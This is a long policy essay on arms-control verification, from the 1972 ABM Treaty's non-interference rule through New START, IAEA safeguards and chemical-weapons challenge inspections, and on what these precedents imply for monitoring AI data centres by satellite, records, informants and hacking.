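In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The negotiators had looked hard for ways to verify limits without entering the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

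Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three promises in almost the same words. Each party is to use its own national technical means to check the other's compliance, in ways that respect international law. Neither party may interfere with the other's means when they are used this way. Neither may use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" of the agreement. The second and third promises together make up the non-interference rule.

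As an exception to the rule, neither side had to change its current practices in building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but putting up a new roof to hide work from satellites would break the agreement. The American delegation was evidently worried about the limits of this exception, because it formally stressed that Article V applied to submarines being fitted out or at their berths.

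Neither treaty required the parties to share their pictures or defined national technical means, so the monitoring stayed as unilateral and secret as before. The treaties did change what the observed state could lawfully do about it. Covering a missile silo had been an ordinary military precaution, but after 1972 it was a violation that the other side could raise in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty set up for compliance questions. The protection extended only to the treaties' subject matter, so the Soviet Union could still hide a tank factory.

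Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it. The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The Interim Agreement counted launchers, which for land-based missiles meant silos, because satellites cannot see a missile in a warehouse. The two sides agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Launchers on trucks were harder to count, and the United States dropped its demand that the agreement explicitly ban them.

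### Open roofs and parked bombers

By 1991 the Soviet Union had deployed long-range missiles on trucks and trains, which were hard to count by satellite alone. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), reproduced in the State Department's *START Treaty*, kept the non-interference rule, dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment, and added "cooperative measures". On request, a party had to display all the movable heavy bombers at a chosen air base in the open, and at chosen mobile-missile sites it had to open the shelter roofs and roll the launchers at least halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it, which gave the other side at least six hours to take pictures. Each party could make seven such requests a year.

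START also required a party testing a missile to broadcast all its onboard measurements, or telemetry, during the flight without encrypting or jamming them, and to hand over tapes afterwards, with an exemption for up to eleven flights a year. The Soviet Union had encoded its test signals under an earlier, looser pledge. Other articles governed physical objects. For example, any railcars a party kept at a site after eliminating its missile trains had to differ from missile launchers in length, width or height enough for satellites to notice.

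These provisions fall between two of the kinds of monitoring. One state still owned the satellites and was the only one to receive their images, but the satellites photographed a scene that the other state had arranged under an agreement.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a very large radar under construction in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", because a radar deep inside a country could guide interceptors defending the whole country. Such radars take years to build, so the ban gave each side early notice if the other began to prepare a nationwide defence.

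The pictures showed that the radar was more than 465 miles (about 750 kilometres) from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow did not deny that the radar existed, but said it would track objects in space, a use that the treaty's agreed statements exempted from a size limit on radars of this type.

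American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Siberian radar. The Pentagon stressed that such radars were the foundation of a nationwide missile defence. CIA officials thought it could give early warning of an American attack, but added that its data could also feed a missile defence, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). The disagreement did not affect the legal case, because the treaty also prohibited an inland early-warning radar. The Reagan administration first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation and dropped the qualification a year later, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

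Outsiders could not check the claim until April 1987, when *Jane's* published a picture from a Swedish commercial supplier that appeared to support it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That year Moscow also let foreign visitors tour the unfinished station, which was unusual.

In July 1988 President Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. The papers are in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. Most of the officials thought the radar met the definition. Opponents of a declaration pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak. Under both options prepared for the president, there would be no START treaty until Moscow resolved the matter.

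The Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1989 it dropped its conditions. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership, though Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, had conceded in a December 1986 internal note that the antenna faced the wrong way. Dismantling began in the spring of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

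The motive, which photographs could not have established, may have been mundane. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, a Ukrainian account, says that the Soviet General Staff moved the station south because an earlier radar in the Arctic had shown how hard it was to build there. An American official had guessed as much in 1985, saying that the Soviets could have complied at somewhat higher cost.

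Two delays in this story bear on AI. Satellites missed a building at least ten storeys high for several years, although its builders were not hiding it. The admission came six years after the detection, when Moscow wanted another treaty from the government that was complaining.

### Whether watching is lawful

Aircraft and satellites fall under different rules. Every state controls the airspace above its territory, so the Soviet Union was enforcing a recognised right when it shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Outer space belongs to no state, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves all states free to use it. Soviet diplomats argued in the early 1960s that spying from orbit was unlawful, but they dropped the objection once the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing that let states photograph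 one another without consent and give the photographed state access to the data at reasonable cost. The principles are not binding and concern natural resources, land use and the environment, so intelligence agencies do not apply them.

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime, though almost every state punishes it at home. Lawyers disagree over whether sending agents into another country violates its sovereignty or whether international law does not regulate it. The same dispute extends to hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of legal experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way an agency carries it out may be.

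Without an agreement, it is equally lawful for a state to hide its facilities. Neither China nor the United States has made a promise about AI that would stop it from putting a data centre inside a mountain.

### Finding AI data centres from orbit

Analysts can recognise a large AI data centre in commercial satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They look for a large, flat-roofed hall with rows of backup generators along its sides, and an electrical substation and cooling equipment nearby. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. In 1972 only two governments could do this kind of monitoring, and they did it in secret. Images now cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a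 newspaper or a small charity can do it publicly.

Epoch AI, whose counts of cooling units give the best public estimates of data centre capacity, learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports, permits and databases rather than from satellite images. Its analysts found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its directory covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments publish permits. An analyst searching a country that publishes little would have much less information.

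Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true figure. In one, a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 megawatts, compared with about 212 calculated from the water flow stated in the permit. In other cases Epoch could compare the model only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's output was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

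Misidentified equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch already knew the location of every site in these tests. The tests measure how well analysts can estimate a data centre's size, but they don't show how often a search would find one whose owner wanted to hide it.

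### From chips to megawatts and back

The power that a given number of chips needs is easy to calculate. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in its 72-chip racks at up to 1,200 watts each. Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. For 100,000 chips:

computing power = 100,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 ≈ 209 MW

Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most other operators:

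total power = 209 MW × 1.2 ≈ 251 MW, or 209 MW × 1.4 ≈ 292 MW

At roughly 100 kilowatts each, the racks holding the same chips would draw about 140 megawatts. The higher number uses the chips' maximum power rating and includes equipment outside the racks.

An intelligence analyst has to estimate power from cooling equipment and then chips from power, and each step adds uncertainty. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a site estimated to hold 100,000 B200s could hold anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. That range assumes the analyst has identified the chip correctly. The older H100 needs less power, and at Nvidia's stated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight, the same 209 megawatts would run about 144,000 of them. Those H100s would have about 37 percent less total processing performance than the 100,000 B200s. Such an estimate could not verify a cap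 of 100,000 chips at a site, because a site holding 120,000 would be well within the margin of error.

The estimate is also for chips held at a single site. If the owner spread the 100,000 chips over 20 sites, each would hold 5,000 and draw about 12.5 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack the usual visual signs. Epoch says its own coverage misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

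### What the building does not reveal

Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because they do not show the number or type of chips in a building, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch's results support using images to estimate power, though with a wide margin of error. Heim and Pilz are largely right about chip type, which Epoch usually infers from which company owns the site and what that company has been buying.

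Thermal images show which substations and cooling systems are under load, according to SatVu, a company that sells them, whereas a photograph shows only what equipment is there. This could reveal that half of a data centre is empty, or that a supposedly idle site is running. Changes over time might also suggest the type of work, since a large training run tends to keep its chips busy around the clock, while customers' requests rise and fall over the day. An operator could obscure this pattern by running other work at night.

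Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks: checking that a state trained its declared models as it says, checking that those models have the properties it claims, detecting undeclared work at known data centres, and detecting it at hidden ones. Satellite images help mainly with the last task, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods. Their national-intelligence layer, which includes human sources, intercepted signals and hacking, could in principle help with all four.

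### Records, informants and hackers

Wasil and colleagues also count energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as national technical means. The label is a stretch, since whistleblowers are not technical instruments, but all of these sources can work without the suspected state's approval.

Customs data can show shipments of chips, transformers and industrial chillers, and the importing government cannot edit the exporting country's copy. These records are more useful because the chip supply chain is concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of its steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Resale through third countries makes the records less reliable, and a country that makes its own chips generates no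 import records for them. Loan agreements, tenders and company filings can show who is paying for a site and its planned size, as Bloomberg's reporters found in western China, but they cannot show whether the chips arrived.

Insiders can reveal what sensors miss. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs taken inside a plant that outsiders had argued about for decades. Israeli agents abducted him and he spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but doubt how well they would work against a determined state, because success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Without an agreement that protects them, employees who report to a foreign government are spies under their own country's law.

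Hacking could reveal what a data centre is computing. An agency inside the centre's network could read the chip inventory, job schedule, code and training logs, and so learn whether a training run had passed some limit. The same access would let it copy the finished model or quietly corrupt it. A company that detects such an intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder came to check compliance, steal the model or sabotage it, and will defend itself against all three. The company might also feed the intruder false logs.

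| Method | What it can establish about a site | What it leaves open about the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | Location, size, construction dates, rough power capacity | Chip type and number, and whether the chips train models or serve users |
| Thermal images | Which parts are running, and when | What they are computing |
| Permits, customs and financial records | Planned power, imported equipment, investors | Whether the chips arrived and what they do |
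| Informants and whistleblowers | Whatever the person saw, including its purpose | Anything the person did not see; others may be unable to confirm the account |
| Cyber intelligence | Chip inventories, job schedules, code, logs | Activity on networks that the agency has not entered, and whether the data are genuine |

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to back this kind of monitoring with a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if a rival approached a decisive lead in AI, a great power would sabotage its project, because the rival might otherwise dominate everyone else or lose control of its system. Possible measures range from espionage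 and covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. They believe MAIM already roughly describes relations between the major powers. To make these relations more stable, they recommend that governments clarify the ladder of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities.

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other after being attacked. The comparison is weak on monitoring, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a MAIM strike has to come before the rival succeeds. The decision to strike therefore depends on intelligence about how far a research project has got.

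Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS and analysts at the RAND Corporation, have raised objections on this point. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a model for customers, and a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm rather than a larger site. Nobody has agreed on how much progress would justify an attack, so a government could strike too late, or strike a harmless project and start a war with a nuclear-armed state. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months if the developer keeps copies of the model elsewhere. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to bury and scatter its chips, which would make monitoring even harder.

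Defenders of the idea answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold, and that large projects are hard to keep secret because they employ many people and companies' security is poor. Belfield describes frontier AI as dependent on huge, visible infrastructure, which lends them some support, although he adds that advances in distributed training would undermine this. Analysts can use satellites to find the largest sites and roughly estimate their size, but they can learn little this way about what a particular training run is about to produce, which is what would trigger an attack. For that, a government would depend on human sources and hacking, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can judge how reliable those are.

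Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a variant called "Deterrence", in which the United States would halt its own frontier development above set thresholds and use every tool of national power to prevent foreign programmes and, if necessary, destroy them. As with export controls, other states would face a limit they had not accepted, but this limit would also apply to the United States.

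### What a non-interference rule for AI would forbid

If two states agreed to limit AI, they could borrow Article XII of the ABM Treaty. It works only alongside a specific limit, because it bans only concealment that hampers the checking of an agreed provision. If the agreement covered data centres above 50 megawatts, the parties could not jam, blind or hack satellites observing them. They also could not try to hide a site by painting its halls to look like warehouses, roofing over its cooling units or building it underground.

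Amazon already builds data centres without visible outside cooling, so the 1972 exception for current building practices would allow them, and other operators could adopt the design and claim engineering reasons. START's approach would work better. The parties could require every covered site to have features that a satellite can recognise, or to run its chips at full load for a few hours on request while the other side took thermal images.

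Extending the rule against interference beyond remote sensing would be much harder. The 1972 treaties protected national technical means only when they operated consistently with international law, and lawyers dispute whether hacking does. A promise not to interfere with a rival's cyber intelligence would amount to a promise not to fix security flaws, which no government would make and no AI company would honour. Banning encryption of the data that passes between chips during training would also be more intrusive than START's ban on encrypting missile telemetry, because that data can expose the model itself and the developer's commercial secrets, while telemetry consists of measurements of one flight.

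This is why proposals for checking computation mostly rely on equipment that the host has agreed to install. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years. One of its schemes requires states to build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

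MAIM would also make a non-interference rule harder to accept, because a state that promised to leave its data centres visible would be helping its rival choose targets. Missile silos were targets too, and both sides left them in plain view after 1972, but the silos were hardened and each side also had submarines that the other could not find. An AI developer has no equivalent protection, so its government would probably want a promise against sabotage before it promised not to conceal data centres.

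### The four questions applied to unilateral monitoring

Under MAIM, a government could use a picture of a data centre to plan an attack, refuse a licence or support a treaty complaint, and the observed state cannot tell which of these the government intends.

A state can monitor another without any legal act, but a clause like Article XII gives the monitored state a narrow duty not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide the items the agreement limits.

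Commercial satellites have reduced intelligence agencies' control over images of large buildings, so a government that accuses another of building an undeclared data centre could cite a picture that anyone can buy. But an accusation about what the chips inside were computing would still rest on secret sources.

A non-interference rule makes hiding a violation in itself, if the other side notices. Without an agreement, hiding breaks no rule, but it may lead a nervous rival to assume the worst.

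## How cooperative verification works in arms control

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the warheads on the missile inside. The owner has to show them, as the United States and Russia regularly did for each other from 2011 to 2020. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A third limit, of 800, covered launchers and bombers whether or not they were deployed. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, whereas START, its 1991 predecessor, had assumed a standard number for each type of missile. This gave a more accurate total but required each side to let foreign inspectors look at the front end of its missiles.

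### One cycle of New START

The cycle began with a declaration. Soon after the treaty took effect in February 2011, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, with technical details such as missile dimensions. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could read on the object itself. If they found a missile whose identifier was missing from the database, or listed at another base, the owner would be expected to explain the discrepancy.

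Notifications kept the database current. Each side told the other when it moved a missile, converted a launcher or sent a heavy bomber abroad for more than 24 hours. They sent these messages through centres in Washington and Moscow that the two governments had set up in the 1980s to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Every six months, each side also sent a complete new database. The U.S. State Department (2023) described most notifications as a way to make inspections more useful. For example, when one side reported that a missile had left for a repair plant, the other side's inspectors knew what they should find at both places, and its satellite analysts knew where to look.

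Each side could then make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, according to the U.S. Defense Department, were at places such as storage sites and formerly declared facilities, partly to confirm that nothing undeclared was there. The inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the site only after they had landed. The host then had to stop moving treaty-limited items at that site. At a missile base, officers told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object on the missile was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. Because the officers did not know in advance which missile the inspectors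 would pick, they risked being caught if they gave a false count for any of them.

Disputes under New START went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met at least twice a year in private. It had no judge and could decide only what both delegations accepted. Much of its work was technical. In February 2012, for instance, it agreed on how much telemetry from missile tests each side would hand over. The treaty required telemetry from at most five launches a year, and the testing side chose which ones. The two governments exchanged it as a gesture of openness, and none of the treaty's limits depended on it.

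By 1 February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account published for the American Society of International Law. The notifications averaged almost six a day over twelve years. All the inspections took place before April 2020. If both countries had used their full quotas for nine treaty years, they would have made 324 inspections, so both must have used nearly every visit they were allowed.

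### How the inspections ended

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it announced an inspection. The next day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the State Department replied that they were for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. That objection is hard to answer, because the exemption covered the whole country. Russia also postponed the commission's November meeting and refused to reschedule it, so the body for settling such disputes was no longer working.

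President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and continue giving notice of missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures that it described as proportionate and reversible. It stopped sharing its six-monthly data in March and most of its notifications in June, and it stopped facilitating Russian inspections.

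In September 2022, in its last declaration before the suspension, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. An excess that small would matter little militarily, but without inspections nobody outside Russia could establish whether it existed.

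New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good but gave no formal answer before the deadline, then called for a new treaty, which he wants China to join. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a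 formal dialogue with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. The treaty's non-interference rule lapsed with its limits, so although each side can still photograph the other's silos, New START no longer stops the other from covering them.

### Weighing nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a different problem, because much of what it checks is powder, liquid or gas. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept the agency's "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. A state declares its material and where it is, and each plant keeps accounts much as a bank does. At the end of each period the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors check the measurements and calculate:

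material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the result would be zero unless someone had taken material. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap matters. The agency's unit for this is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For each quantity, it also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

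| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are harder to meet at large plants. The agency expects errors of about 1 percent when it balances the plutonium accounts of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. A plant extracting 8,000 kilograms a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have:

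yearly error ≈ 8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities

Closing the accounts every month reduces the throughput in each balance to about 670 kilograms and the error to about 7 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. Small thefts spread over many months could still go undetected within the error, so inspectors add seals, cameras and instruments inside the process.

Critics have also argued that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a competent designer would need far less than the agency assumes. The agency has kept its figures, which allow for the material a state would lose in manufacturing its first weapon. Lowering them would mean more inspections at every plant in the world.

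A state's accounts can also balance while it runs a secret plant elsewhere. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the original safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The most influential case was Iraq. In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that most states have since accepted. It extends declarations to uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories making equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work.

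Baker reports no known major failures of the strongest verification system in each of three fields: safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the US–Russian inspection treaties and the network that monitors for nuclear tests. The record is encouraging but thin, because he finds at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and any successful attempts would be unknown. National intelligence is also partly responsible for this record. For example, inspections under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited.

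### Inspecting a place nobody declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with undeclared sites more directly. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, but any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention. Its 41-state Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of its members.

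The inspected state may receive only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours, or four and a half days. Until then, the inspectors watch the exits and may examine departing vehicles. The delay is a weakness because it gives the host time to hide papers or clean equipment, but chemical residues are hard to remove completely and a truckload of shells would have to pass the inspectors.

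Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and switch off computer screens. It can ask the inspectors to test samples only for banned chemicals and their traces. In a building with many rooms, it can let the inspectors choose a few at random instead of opening all of them. If the host keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern about compliance another way. Inspectors can therefore check a secret aircraft factory for nerve gas without learning much about the aircraft.

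The challenge inspection procedure went unused throughout the convention's first quarter-century, even though parties accused one another of serious violations. A request is a public accusation, and it may expose the intelligence behind it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may face a retaliatory request. Supporters say that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating. They may be right, but there would also be no requests if nobody dared to make one. States that want to use challenge inspections against a determined violator would also be relying on an untested right.

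### Consent, pressure and the way out

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules on consent to treaties. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Article 51 does the same if someone coerced a state's representative into signing.

Neither article expressly covers economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen developing states proposed defining "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would cast doubt on many treaties, since rich countries almost always bargain with trade and aid. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in treaty-making. If a supplier threatened to stop selling reactors to a country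 unless it accepted inspections, the resulting treaty would therefore probably be valid. But the customer could fairly complain that its consent meant little, and it would have reason to cooperate no more than the text required.

States can also withdraw their consent. New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention each let a party leave with about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The party must state its reasons. A buyer of licensed goods, by contrast, cannot withdraw from another country's export law.

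New START had no clause on suspension, so Russia relied on general treaty law. It accused the United States of a material breach and also claimed that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. The second argument is hard to establish, because the change must remove an essential basis of the original consent and radically transform the duties still to be performed. The war in Ukraine had changed relations between the two countries, but counting warheads in 2023 was much the same task as in 2011. No court had authority to decide whether the suspension was lawful, and inspections did not resume.

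### Who learns what

Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other almost the same information. In the first year, their inspectors often visited within days of each other. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that her side would announce an inspection about a day after the Russians announced one. Each party knew what it would have to show and that the other would show the same. The two governments kept the detailed data to themselves. The public received only the totals, twice a year, usually from the State Department, although the Russian International Affairs Council reports that Russia's Foreign Ministry also began releasing them near the end of the treaty.

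Nuclear safeguards treat states less equally, because the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept inspection of their weapons programmes. Inspected states disclose their nuclear material accounts to the IAEA, whose staff must keep commercial and industrial secrets. A state can also reject an individual inspector. Other governments see the agency's conclusions and some summary figures. The agency's Board of Governors reports any violation it finds to the UN Security Council. The OPCW also classifies the information it receives by sensitivity and limits who may read it.

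These rules bind the inspectorate, but they cannot control how a government uses what its own citizens have legitimately seen. For example, an American officer who has walked through a Russian missile base remembers where the gates are. Many states refuse inspections altogether because of this problem.

### Why states refuse

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals spend so much on arms when both would save money by agreeing not to. They conclude that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to reveal enough to show that a rival is complying, but anything it reveals about the rival's forces could help an enemy in a war. An agreement is possible only if:

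access needed for assurance ≤ access that the inspected state can safely allow

Around 1960 the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and secrecy hid their number and locations. Inspectors travelling freely through the country could have revealed this information to a stronger opponent. American officials often took the Soviet leaders' refusal of such inspections as a sign that they planned to cheat, but refusing made sense even if they did not plan to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between transparency and security in the arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991.

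The inequality is a simplification because it treats access as a single quantity. Warhead covers and managed access let inspectors answer one question while hiding much else, so negotiators can sometimes lower the left side without giving up assurance. The theory also does not apply to a state that simply wants the weapons. A government that expects to win an arms race will refuse inspections whether or not they are safe, and may cite spying as a more acceptable reason.

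Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One is how easily an observer can distinguish a military use from a civilian one, which determines how intrusive the monitoring must be. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and other military activity, which determines how much unrelated information an inspector would see. An agreement is hardest to reach when military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and the technology is highly integrated.

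Missile silos are an easy case for verification. A silo is large, does not move and has no civilian purpose, so satellites were enough to check the 1972 limits on launchers. Limits on warheads required inspectors at the silo, but these inspections revealed little sensitive information because a missile base contains little except missiles, and a cover over each warhead hid most of the secret details.

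Compliance with a ban on biological weapons is hard to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*), and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Its parties began negotiating a protocol to add one in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without making cheating much easier to detect. The United States, Britain and Russia had already agreed in the early 1990s to inspect one another's biological sites, including commercial ones, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention with an enormous secret programme. Those visits left each side suspicious of the others, and the process lapsed.

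The theory fits both cases, though both also have other explanations. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its generals saw little use for them, so in 1972 it had less reason to insist on checks. Daley adds that disputes over export controls and defensive research helped defeat the protocol. The chemical convention is a harder test of the theory, because governments accepted inspections of the chemical industry even though it is as integrated into civilian life as biotechnology. However, chemical weapons agents leave distinctive traces that instruments can identify, so they are easier to distinguish than their factories suggest, and managed access reduces the difficulty that integration creates. This suggests that the two variables describe how hard the negotiators' task is, and that good inspection rules can sometimes overcome that difficulty. AI data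 centres will test the limits of such rules, because they mix permitted and restricted work on the same chips.

### Three inspections or seven

Even where inspection is possible, states have to decide how much is enough. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

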